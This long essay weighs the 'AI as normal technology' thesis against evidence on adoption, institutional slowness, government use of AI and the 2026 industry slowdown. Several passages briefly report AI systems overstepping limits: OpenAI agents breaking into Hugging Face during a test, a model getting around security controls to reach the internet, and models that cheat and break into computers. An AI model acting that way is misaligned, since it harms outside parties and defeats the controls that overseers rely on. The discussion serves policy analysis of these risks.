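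The second limit explains why some products take much longer than others. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but their developers needed more than two decades because each version had to be safe before they could try it on more roads.

Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had partly been predicting what doctors already knew. Failures like this make institutions cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old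 statistical techniques.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the stages after invention would still take as long as people and organisations need. They repeated the point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 brought them new readers. They wrote that these readers had misunderstood, because a model's quality, whether weak or brilliant, is not evidence for or against their view.

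### Why factories waited forty years for electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity usually began by replacing the engine with one large motor but kept the shaft and belts, which saved them very little.

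The large gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few owners would tear down a sound steam-powered factory to do this, so electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1900 and did not pass half until about 1920. David attributed roughly half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

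Electrification supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about redesign, but AI will probably take less time. Electrification took forty years partly because power stations had to be built and electricity had to become cheap, whereas a company can subscribe to a chatbot in minutes.

In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 15 technologies had reached each of 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years after invention. The lag was typically about four years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin estimated average lags of about 120 years for steamships and motor ships and seven years for the internet.

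But these lags measure how long a technology took to arrive in a country. Comin and Mestieri also measured how heavily people used it afterwards, and found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies but falling further behind in how much they use them. ChatGPT reached most of the world almost at once. The shrinking lags are therefore good evidence about arrival, which has already happened for AI, but little evidence about how long heavy use will take to follow.

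### What the figures show so far

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the same distinction when they discuss AI. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, whereas only 20% had used a personal computer within three years of the first mass-market model. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey's estimate of the gain in labour productivity, 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, implies that people got about 25% more done in an hour with AI. At that rate, using AI in every working hour would raise output by a one-time 25%, which is a large gain but much smaller than that of an industrial revolution.

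*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that better comparisons than the computer are social media, search engines and smartphones, which all spread within years. It also points out that a survey of adults misses the AI that companies build into their own software. Both objections are fair, and the survey also predates the common use of AI agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor were also too quick to dismiss ChatGPT's growth. Their guide argued that the figure of 100 million users in two months mostly counted curious people, and that the number had only doubled a year later. By October 2025 OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users, though that figure doesn't show how much they used it. For almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

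Revenue is a better sign of serious use, because customers stop paying for tools they don't need. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and in September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. A month earlier, Reuters had reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. If both reports are right, the two companies have grown very fast, but their combined revenue is still less than half a percent of American GDP.

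The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If adoption continues from that pace along the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, it would reach half of firms in a little over three years and 90% in about nine. But a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has automated its call centre, so 90% of firms could be using AI while most work remains unchanged.

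The evidence of results is weaker than the evidence of adoption. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At those rates, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. People still have to decide what to build, check it and find users for it.

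Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, and it happened in software, where AI is strongest and regulation is light. But it doesn't rule out a sudden change later. In 1905, factories had many electric motors but almost no productivity gain from them, and productivity didn't start rising quickly until fifteen years later. Flat profits also fit MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, in which AI contributes little until shortly before the sudden change.

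Narayanan and Kapoor used to think that AI's spread only felt unusually fast because people always exaggerate the change they are living through. In the guide they say they were wrong. People came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections improved, but each new AI capability reaches everyone at once, and everyone has to decide whether to use it. They think this has made AI spread slightly faster, and made its spread feel much faster than it is.

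### Ways around a slow institution

Factories had to reorganize to use electric motors, but *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's analysis of the essay, raises the possibility that AI could adapt to workplaces as they are. A system that could do a whole job might join a company much as a new employee does, reading the same emails and reporting to the same manager.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system would have to learn it separately in each workplace, often from data the company doesn't want to share. This would certainly slow AI down, but perhaps not by decades, because human recruits learn the same things in months. Electrification suggests a better answer. The easy way to electrify a factory was to install a single large motor as a drop-in replacement for the steam engine, but this also brought the smallest gains.

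Radiology is a test of the whole-job idea. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes in his slides that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any particular skill. He suggests a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Part of a radiologist's job is being legally responsible for the diagnosis, and a better model would not change who the law holds responsible.

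A slow organisation can also lose its customers to a fast one. Newman's examples of faster competitors include start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws. If firms built around AI won 5% of their older rivals' remaining customers each year, they would have 40% of the market after ten years, even if none of the older firms changed. Electricity similarly spread fastest in growing industries, because they were building new factories anyway.

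Narayanan and Kapoor reply that careless companies tend to lose. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while regulators revoked Cruise's licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. A few companies in one closely watched industry are weak evidence, and the argument holds only where customers or regulators notice the harm. The essay also explicitly excludes military AI, so the argument doesn't cover rivalry between armies, where governments may feel the most pressure to move fast.

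Competition puts much less pressure on legislatures and research funders, as Pierson, and Nielsen and Qiu, pointed out. AI could therefore transform the economy while government stayed much the same, which is the lag Ogburn described.

New AI methods are put to use fastest inside the AI companies themselves, where engineers invent the methods, build the tools and use them, often in the same week, and need hardly anyone's permission. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote about 90% of its own code. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

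The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* imagines superhuman AI within a few years, bases its case mainly on AI improving itself. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that this will begin within two to ten years and make AI capable enough that the limits they describe become irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these limits lie outside the AI, so a system that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for a drug trial, a court or a customer. They concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

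Both sides are partly right, and they disagree less than they seem to. Faster research inside a laboratory directly speeds up only the first stage. A much more capable system could shorten the second, by producing reliable products with less trial and error, and perhaps the third, by being easier to use. It would do the least to shorten the fourth, where the delay comes from people who have the right to say no. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology* says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

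### Harm needs nobody's approval

A hospital that wants to use AI to find tumours needs a supplier, a budget, a regulator's approval and trained staff, but someone who wants to use AI to break into the hospital's computers needs only the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption. They therefore base their case about misuse on a separate argument, about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

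Their essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about AI's effect on jobs but not about its dangers. He points to average economic growth and unemployment below 5% as signs that AI is so far a normal technology for the economy. But he thinks it could quickly become dangerous in ways that even its developers don't foresee.

This asymmetry means that slow institutions may delay AI's benefits far more than its harms. Suppose criminals can use a new capability one month after its release, but a hospital needs 19 months to install the defence. The hospital is then exposed for 18 months. If a new capability of this kind arrives once a year, the hospital will have an average of 1.5 unprotected weaknesses at any time (18/12). If one arrives every four months, it will have an average of 4.5, three times as many, even though it installs defences as quickly as before.

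Some harmful uses of AI cost very little. In April 2026 Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues reported an experiment in which an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it through Apple's review process. The agent made two errors along the way, forgetting where it had stored some login details, which a person had to fix, and inventing a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app and the rest to checking on its progress. A spammer could therefore build and submit a thousand such apps for $25,000. The researchers warned Apple a month before they published.

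Without Apple adopting anything, other people's use of AI would have changed its reviewers' work, as it has for journals, grant panels and universities. Being slow therefore does little to protect an institution from other people's use of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have two good replies. The first is that defenders can use the same tools. Software that finds security flaws far faster than any person has been freely available for years, and it has mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than an intruder does. The second is that many harms also involve slow steps. A terrorist with instructions for a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of those harder to get.

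Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the change will be painless. In the early years of the internet, a 15-year-old could knock major websites offline, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. To protect them, governments would have to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the US federal government is not known for doing this well, which they blame on decades of accumulating veto points. This is awkward for their thesis, because the slowness that is supposed to give society time also delays the defences it needs to build in that time.

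The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, by OpenAI agents taking part in a test, is harder for them to explain. They had written in their guide that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, but here AI harmed an outside company before anyone had adopted it. A defender of the thesis could say that letting agents run at all is a kind of deployment, or that the breach was an ordinary security failure, but in either case none of the later speed limits applied.

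The thesis also gives governments no reason to postpone laws on harms that AI already causes. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not apply to laws on existing problems such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### What would tell the two views apart

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. That makes it hard to test. When supporters of *AI 2027* ask what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they expect it to look much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035. They also say the two sides can't agree on how fast AI is spreading now.

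Both sides expect AI test scores to improve, so better scores won't settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues propose two more demanding signs that long timelines need revising: AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. These would be strong evidence against anyone who doubts that AI can improve quickly, but weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who could accept both and still expect hospitals and courts to take decades to adapt.

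A fairer test would compare companies that gave AI agents existing jobs with similar companies that redesigned their work around AI. If the first group gained nearly as much as the second, AI would not need the kind of reorganisation that electricity did, and the main historical argument that the transition will take decades would fail. If the first group kept buying agents while its profits stayed flat, the argument would gain support. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's measures could provide a similar test in software. If AI can take over the remaining steps between writing code and releasing it, releases should start to catch up with coding activity.

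A forty-year lag like electricity's, counted from ChatGPT's release, would end in 2062, so a lasting doubling of national productivity growth by the early 2030s would be very hard to reconcile with that precedent. In 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast self-improvement within two to ten years, and that forecast will have failed if none has begun by 2035. For harms, the useful measure is how long it takes, after criminals first use a new capability, for most hospitals or small agencies to have a defence against it. Governments could start recording that now.

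## Speeding up institutions or slowing down AI

If criminals can use a new AI capability one month after its release and hospitals need 19 months to install a defence, governments can try to help hospitals move faster or delay criminals' use of the capability. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared politicians dealing with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By September 2026, he also wanted AI companies to slow down. Meanwhile, some governments were trying to work faster by using AI.

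### Which steps AI can shorten

Most public decisions go through five steps, and AI helps with some parts of each far more than with others.

| Step | What AI can shorten | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Searching records, summarising studies | Inspecting workplaces, running trials |
| Drafting | Writing a first version, checking it against existing law | Agreeing what the rule should achieve |
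| Consultation | Sorting and summarising comments | Giving people time to hear about the proposal and reply |
| Approval | Preparing briefings and legal advice | Votes, signatures, court challenges |
| Execution | Handling routine claims and letters | Hiring, inspections, appeals |

Some of the slowness is deliberate. An American agency normally gives the public about 60 days to comment on an important proposal, and a major rule can't take effect until 60 days after publication. A White House office may spend up to 90 days reviewing the proposal and another 90 on the final version. These steps add up to about ten months, just over a tenth of the 93 months that OSHA, the workplace safety agency, took on average to issue a standard. White House reviews sometimes exceed the limit, and the review of OSHA's draft rule on silica dust lasted about two and a half years.

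Drafting probably explains little of the rest of the time. If writing took 15 of the 93 months and AI made it instant, an OSHA standard would still take 78 months. The agency has to collect evidence that will stand up in court, and a language model can't get its inspectors into factories.

### What governments have gained so far

The US Department of Transportation has some of the most ambitious plans for using AI to write rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Officials apparently believed that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026). Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* reports that the department's top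 lawyer wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect.

In a demonstration to staff, Gemini produced a draft proposal within minutes, but its drafts often lacked text that the law requires (*USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026)). This shows that the department can get a draft quickly, but not that it can finish a rule quickly. A careless draft may move the delay from the agency to the courts, where OSHA's fastest standard failed.

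Other agencies use AI for narrower jobs. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes tools that sort public comments and a Treasury tool that looks for regulations to repeal. In 2025 the Washington Post reported on a similar tool from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team President Trump had set up. The tool went through more than 1,000 sections of housing rules in under two weeks, though a housing official said it made several mistakes. Once a tool has found a rule to repeal, the agency generally still has to consult the public before repealing it, just as it does before issuing a rule.

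Britain has published more useful measurements. The government's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. In a trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot, it found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

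AI will also give officials more to read. In 2017, before ChatGPT existed, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake. An agency that uses AI to sort comments may only keep up with the added volume from people using AI to write them.

### Layers of rules

Jennifer Pahlka founded the non-profit Code for America and helped create the US Digital Service. In *Recoding America* (2023) and a later essay, "AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity", she argues that layers of accumulated rules block American government, and that slow paperwork is a symptom. Congress passes a fairly flexible law, but each office below interprets it a little more strictly, because officials get into trouble more often for breaking a procedure than for a bad result. Suggestions have become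 requirements by the time they reach the people doing the work.

Her clearest example comes from the pandemic, when she helped California deal with a huge backlog of unemployment claims. One claims processor who kept calling himself the new guy had worked there for 17 years. The colleagues who really understood the rules had been there for 25 years or more. The state hired thousands of people, but they couldn't handle the difficult claims, and training them took up the time of those who could.

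A chatbot might help the new staff navigate the rules, but it might also make the rules bearable enough that nobody bothers to simplify them. Pahlka would rather use AI to find rules that the government can drop. San Francisco has tried this with Stanford researchers, who used AI to search the city's laws for every report that officials have to write and found around 500. The city attorney then proposed dropping or changing many of these requirements. AI can do such a search much faster than lawyers can, but the city's elected supervisors still had to vote on the changes.

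Pahlka's evidence is mostly cases she saw from the inside, many of them about computer systems and benefits, so it doesn't show how much of government's delay the layers cause. It does fit OSHA's record. The agency needs at least a year to design an industry survey and get permission to send it out, partly because of a 1980 law meant to reduce paperwork. But some layers exist because people got hurt. Australia's Robodebt scheme was very quick after the government removed the step in which a person checked each debt. Reformers have to find out what a rule protects before deleting it, and that takes time from experienced staff who already have too little.

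### Preparing in advance

Institutions can complete some of the slow steps before anyone needs the result. Regulators have already approved how manufacturers make flu vaccines, for example, so a company can update its vaccine for each year's strains without repeating the full set of trials. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky proposed something similar for AI, which he called "if-then commitments". A company or government debates and decides before an emergency how it will respond if tests show that a model can, for example, help a novice build a biological weapon.

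Lizka Vaintrob of the research group Forethought warns that governments that put off using AI until a crisis may have to adopt powerful tools in a rush and without proper safeguards. She and Owen Cotton-Barratt also want developers to build tools that help with decisions sooner, including AI for forecasting and negotiating agreements, so that officials have them before the most dangerous capabilities arrive.

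The burden of these proposals is small compared with the harm they might prevent. Their weakness is political, since today's ministers would bear that burden and later ones would benefit. They also work best for dangers that someone has already imagined. For example, an if-then rule about biological weapons would not have stopped AI agents from breaking into a statistics portal.

### When to adopt a technology that might do harm

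The alternative is to slow down AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) analyzes when this makes economic sense. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to cause serious harm, some of the sectors that switched won't be able to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots after learning that they had damaged students' education.

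A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the chance that the harm exists, λ is the yearly rate at which it would appear, η is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology, and L is what society would lose if that happened. Acemoglu and Lensman's example uses 20% for μ, 5% for λ and 50% for η, which multiply to a 0.5% chance per year of getting stuck with a harmful technology.

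In a sector where the harm would exactly cancel out what the new technology produces, L equals 50 years of present output at the model's interest and growth rates. The new technology would therefore have to be 25% better than the old one to be worth the risk (0.5% × 50). Where the harm would be five times as large as the output, no improvement would be enough at first, because the model assumes that a more capable technology would also do more harm.

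Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that the harm exists. In the example, μ falls from 20% to about 13% after ten years and 8% after twenty. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up. It takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. A more promising technology should take longer to spread everywhere because the possible damage also grows faster, and because a short wait gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

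Those are very long delays, and they depend heavily on the assumptions:

- The two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain nothing. On these numbers even the safest sectors would wait about nine years for the faster-growing technology and 18 for the slower one. If the new technology started out 30% better, they would switch at once.
- If the harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner, although a gradual start is still best.
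- Society learns about the harm at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can learn only by using it, early trials in a few sectors may be worthwhile.
- Nobody can prevent misuse. If regulation could, faster adoption might be right.

The model also requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, 4% a year in the example. A century of progress in ten years would break that condition, so the 40- and 60-year figures are of little use for judging MacAskill and Moorhouse's fast decade. The reasoning about harms that people can't undo may still apply.

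Acemoglu and Lensman argue that companies left to themselves would adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-written disinformation that was terrible for democracy. In theory, a separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about each one. A simpler rule would keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time and let companies in the others decide for themselves. The EU's AI Act is roughly similar, since its requirements depend on how risky a use is.

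### Time to build defences

A rule that keeps AI out of hospitals doesn't stop attackers from using AI against them. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, addresses this problem in her blog post *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She starts with how quickly AI gets cheaper to copy. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and Bernardi and colleagues report that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. To keep a particular capability out of circulation, a government would have to monitor more and more people, eventually including anyone with a good gaming computer.

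Toner proposes using what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the period between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Governments could use this time to train power grid operators, stockpile protective equipment, or pay for defensive software built with the newest models. They could lengthen the buffer by forecasting better, or by getting companies to delay the open release of the most capable models.

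There may be little time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. With that lag, a hospital that needed 19 months to install a defence, and started when the capability first appeared, would be exposed for 16 months. If a forecast let it start a year earlier, it would be exposed for four.

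Pausing work on the newest models doesn't necessarily lengthen the buffer. If developers of open models depend on copying the leaders, a pause delays everyone and gives defenders extra months. If open developers can make progress on their own, they catch up during the pause, and a dangerous capability may become public with less warning. Delaying the release of a finished model is more useful for this purpose, because its developer can tell defenders what is coming. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

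Toner accepts that buffers may not always be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience of criminals getting better tools, but none of machines that escape human control.

### The slowdown of 2026

In the summer of 2026, people in the AI industry circulated a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post supporting it, argued for slowing down so that society could adapt before very fast change strained its already fragile institutions. By then, companies were holding back some work after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and later that month Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several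 weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that capabilities were improving too fast for safety work to keep up, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

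President Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press and CBS News. OpenAI did pause that month, after one of its models got around security controls to reach the internet. The company said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

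On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, but that smaller-scale research continued.

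Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposed a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, and would let regulators block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. The essay gave no figures for the capability thresholds.

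OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as developers showed they had adequate safeguards.

So far the delays have been short. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, Anthropic's minimum delay of six weeks equals about a third of a doubling. The waiting periods could add up to a longer delay. Suppose a company trains a frontier model every four months and can't begin the next until it can use the last. A 14-day wait would make each cycle about 12% longer, and a 60- to 90-day wait roughly 50% to 75% longer. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers would keep working with older models during the wait.

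Outsiders also have trouble confirming that anything slowed down. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. The company had disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, and the delay was probably real, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Embedded evaluators could check the next delay, if they were free to publish what they found.

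### What a year or two would buy

Amodei wants the extra time mainly for research on making AI safe, and mentions public deliberation as a further benefit. Institutions would benefit less from the extra time than laboratories would. Suppose a slowdown delays AI from reaching a critical level in four years to six. A law that took 63 months, as the EU's rules for general-purpose models did, would be ready in time only because of the slowdown. An average OSHA standard would be late even with the slowdown, and an agency that Congress created as quickly as NASA would be ready without it. The two years therefore matter most for moderately difficult reforms that are already under way.

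A slowdown in AI would seldom provide enough time for a large reform that began when the slowdown did. The fastest political reforms followed a defeat, a collapse or an emergency, and even the ozone treaty took 28 months.

Slowing down AI could also weaken the pressure for reform. If a reform is attempted once a year and needs five independent consents, each with a 70% chance, it has a 52% chance of passing within four years and a 67% chance within six. But if the slower pace made the danger seem less urgent, and the chance of each consent fell to 65%, the reform would have the same 52% chance after six years as it would have had after four.

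If the two years went into stretching the fast decade instead of postponing it, a century of progress would take twelve years. Technology would advance a little over eight times as fast as today rather than ten times, and a legislature's two-year term would span nearly 17 years of change at today's rate rather than 20. The slower pace would help, but the legislature would still be far behind.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, two years without a disaster lower the chance of a hidden harm only from 20% to 18.5%. If signs of harm typically appeared in two years instead of twenty, the same wait would lower it to about 8%. Careful testing might reveal harm sooner, which is a good reason to use the wait for tests and monitoring.

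### The case against waiting

The most common objection to slowing down AI is that rivals will not wait. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sees the same rivalry as a reason to pause. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore argues that the United States should pause now to show that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

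Neither of them can be confident about how China would respond. Its government might see a pause as evidence that the danger was real, or as an opportunity. Under an agreement, inspectors would at least have something physical to inspect, because training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Toner thinks features built into the chips might one day help verify compliance, although they need much more technical work.

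American companies also have trouble agreeing among themselves, because a court might treat an agreement to slow down as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether such an agreement would be legal. An act of Congress would solve that problem. AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already require companies to slow down, but a reader replied that no existing law allows this and that a new one would take too long. If the reader is right, slowing AI depends on Congress, which has been too slow to keep up with it.

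Waiting also harms people who need new treatments soon. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei hopes, a two-year delay would lead to a great many preventable deaths. Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that little is lost in a short delay doesn't resolve this problem, because their calculation includes output over the whole future, most of which belongs to people who would be alive after the delay. A selective slowdown is a better reply. For example, a rule against using the newest model to design its successor would leave scientists free to use existing models to work on diseases.

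Finally, people may waste the time gained from a slowdown. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, but the leading companies carried on. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. Today's models do cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study that behaviour. Institutions have less of an excuse for delay. MIT could have begun its review of teaching three years earlier, and the EU had more than five years to prepare technical standards for its rules on high-risk AI but still had to postpone the rules.

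A fixed end date makes this worse, because the pause ends whether or not anyone has done the work. Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals would instead hold developers back until they had adequate safeguards. Governments could add other conditions, such as a working system for reporting incidents and tested defences in most hospitals, and publish monthly updates on their progress towards meeting them.
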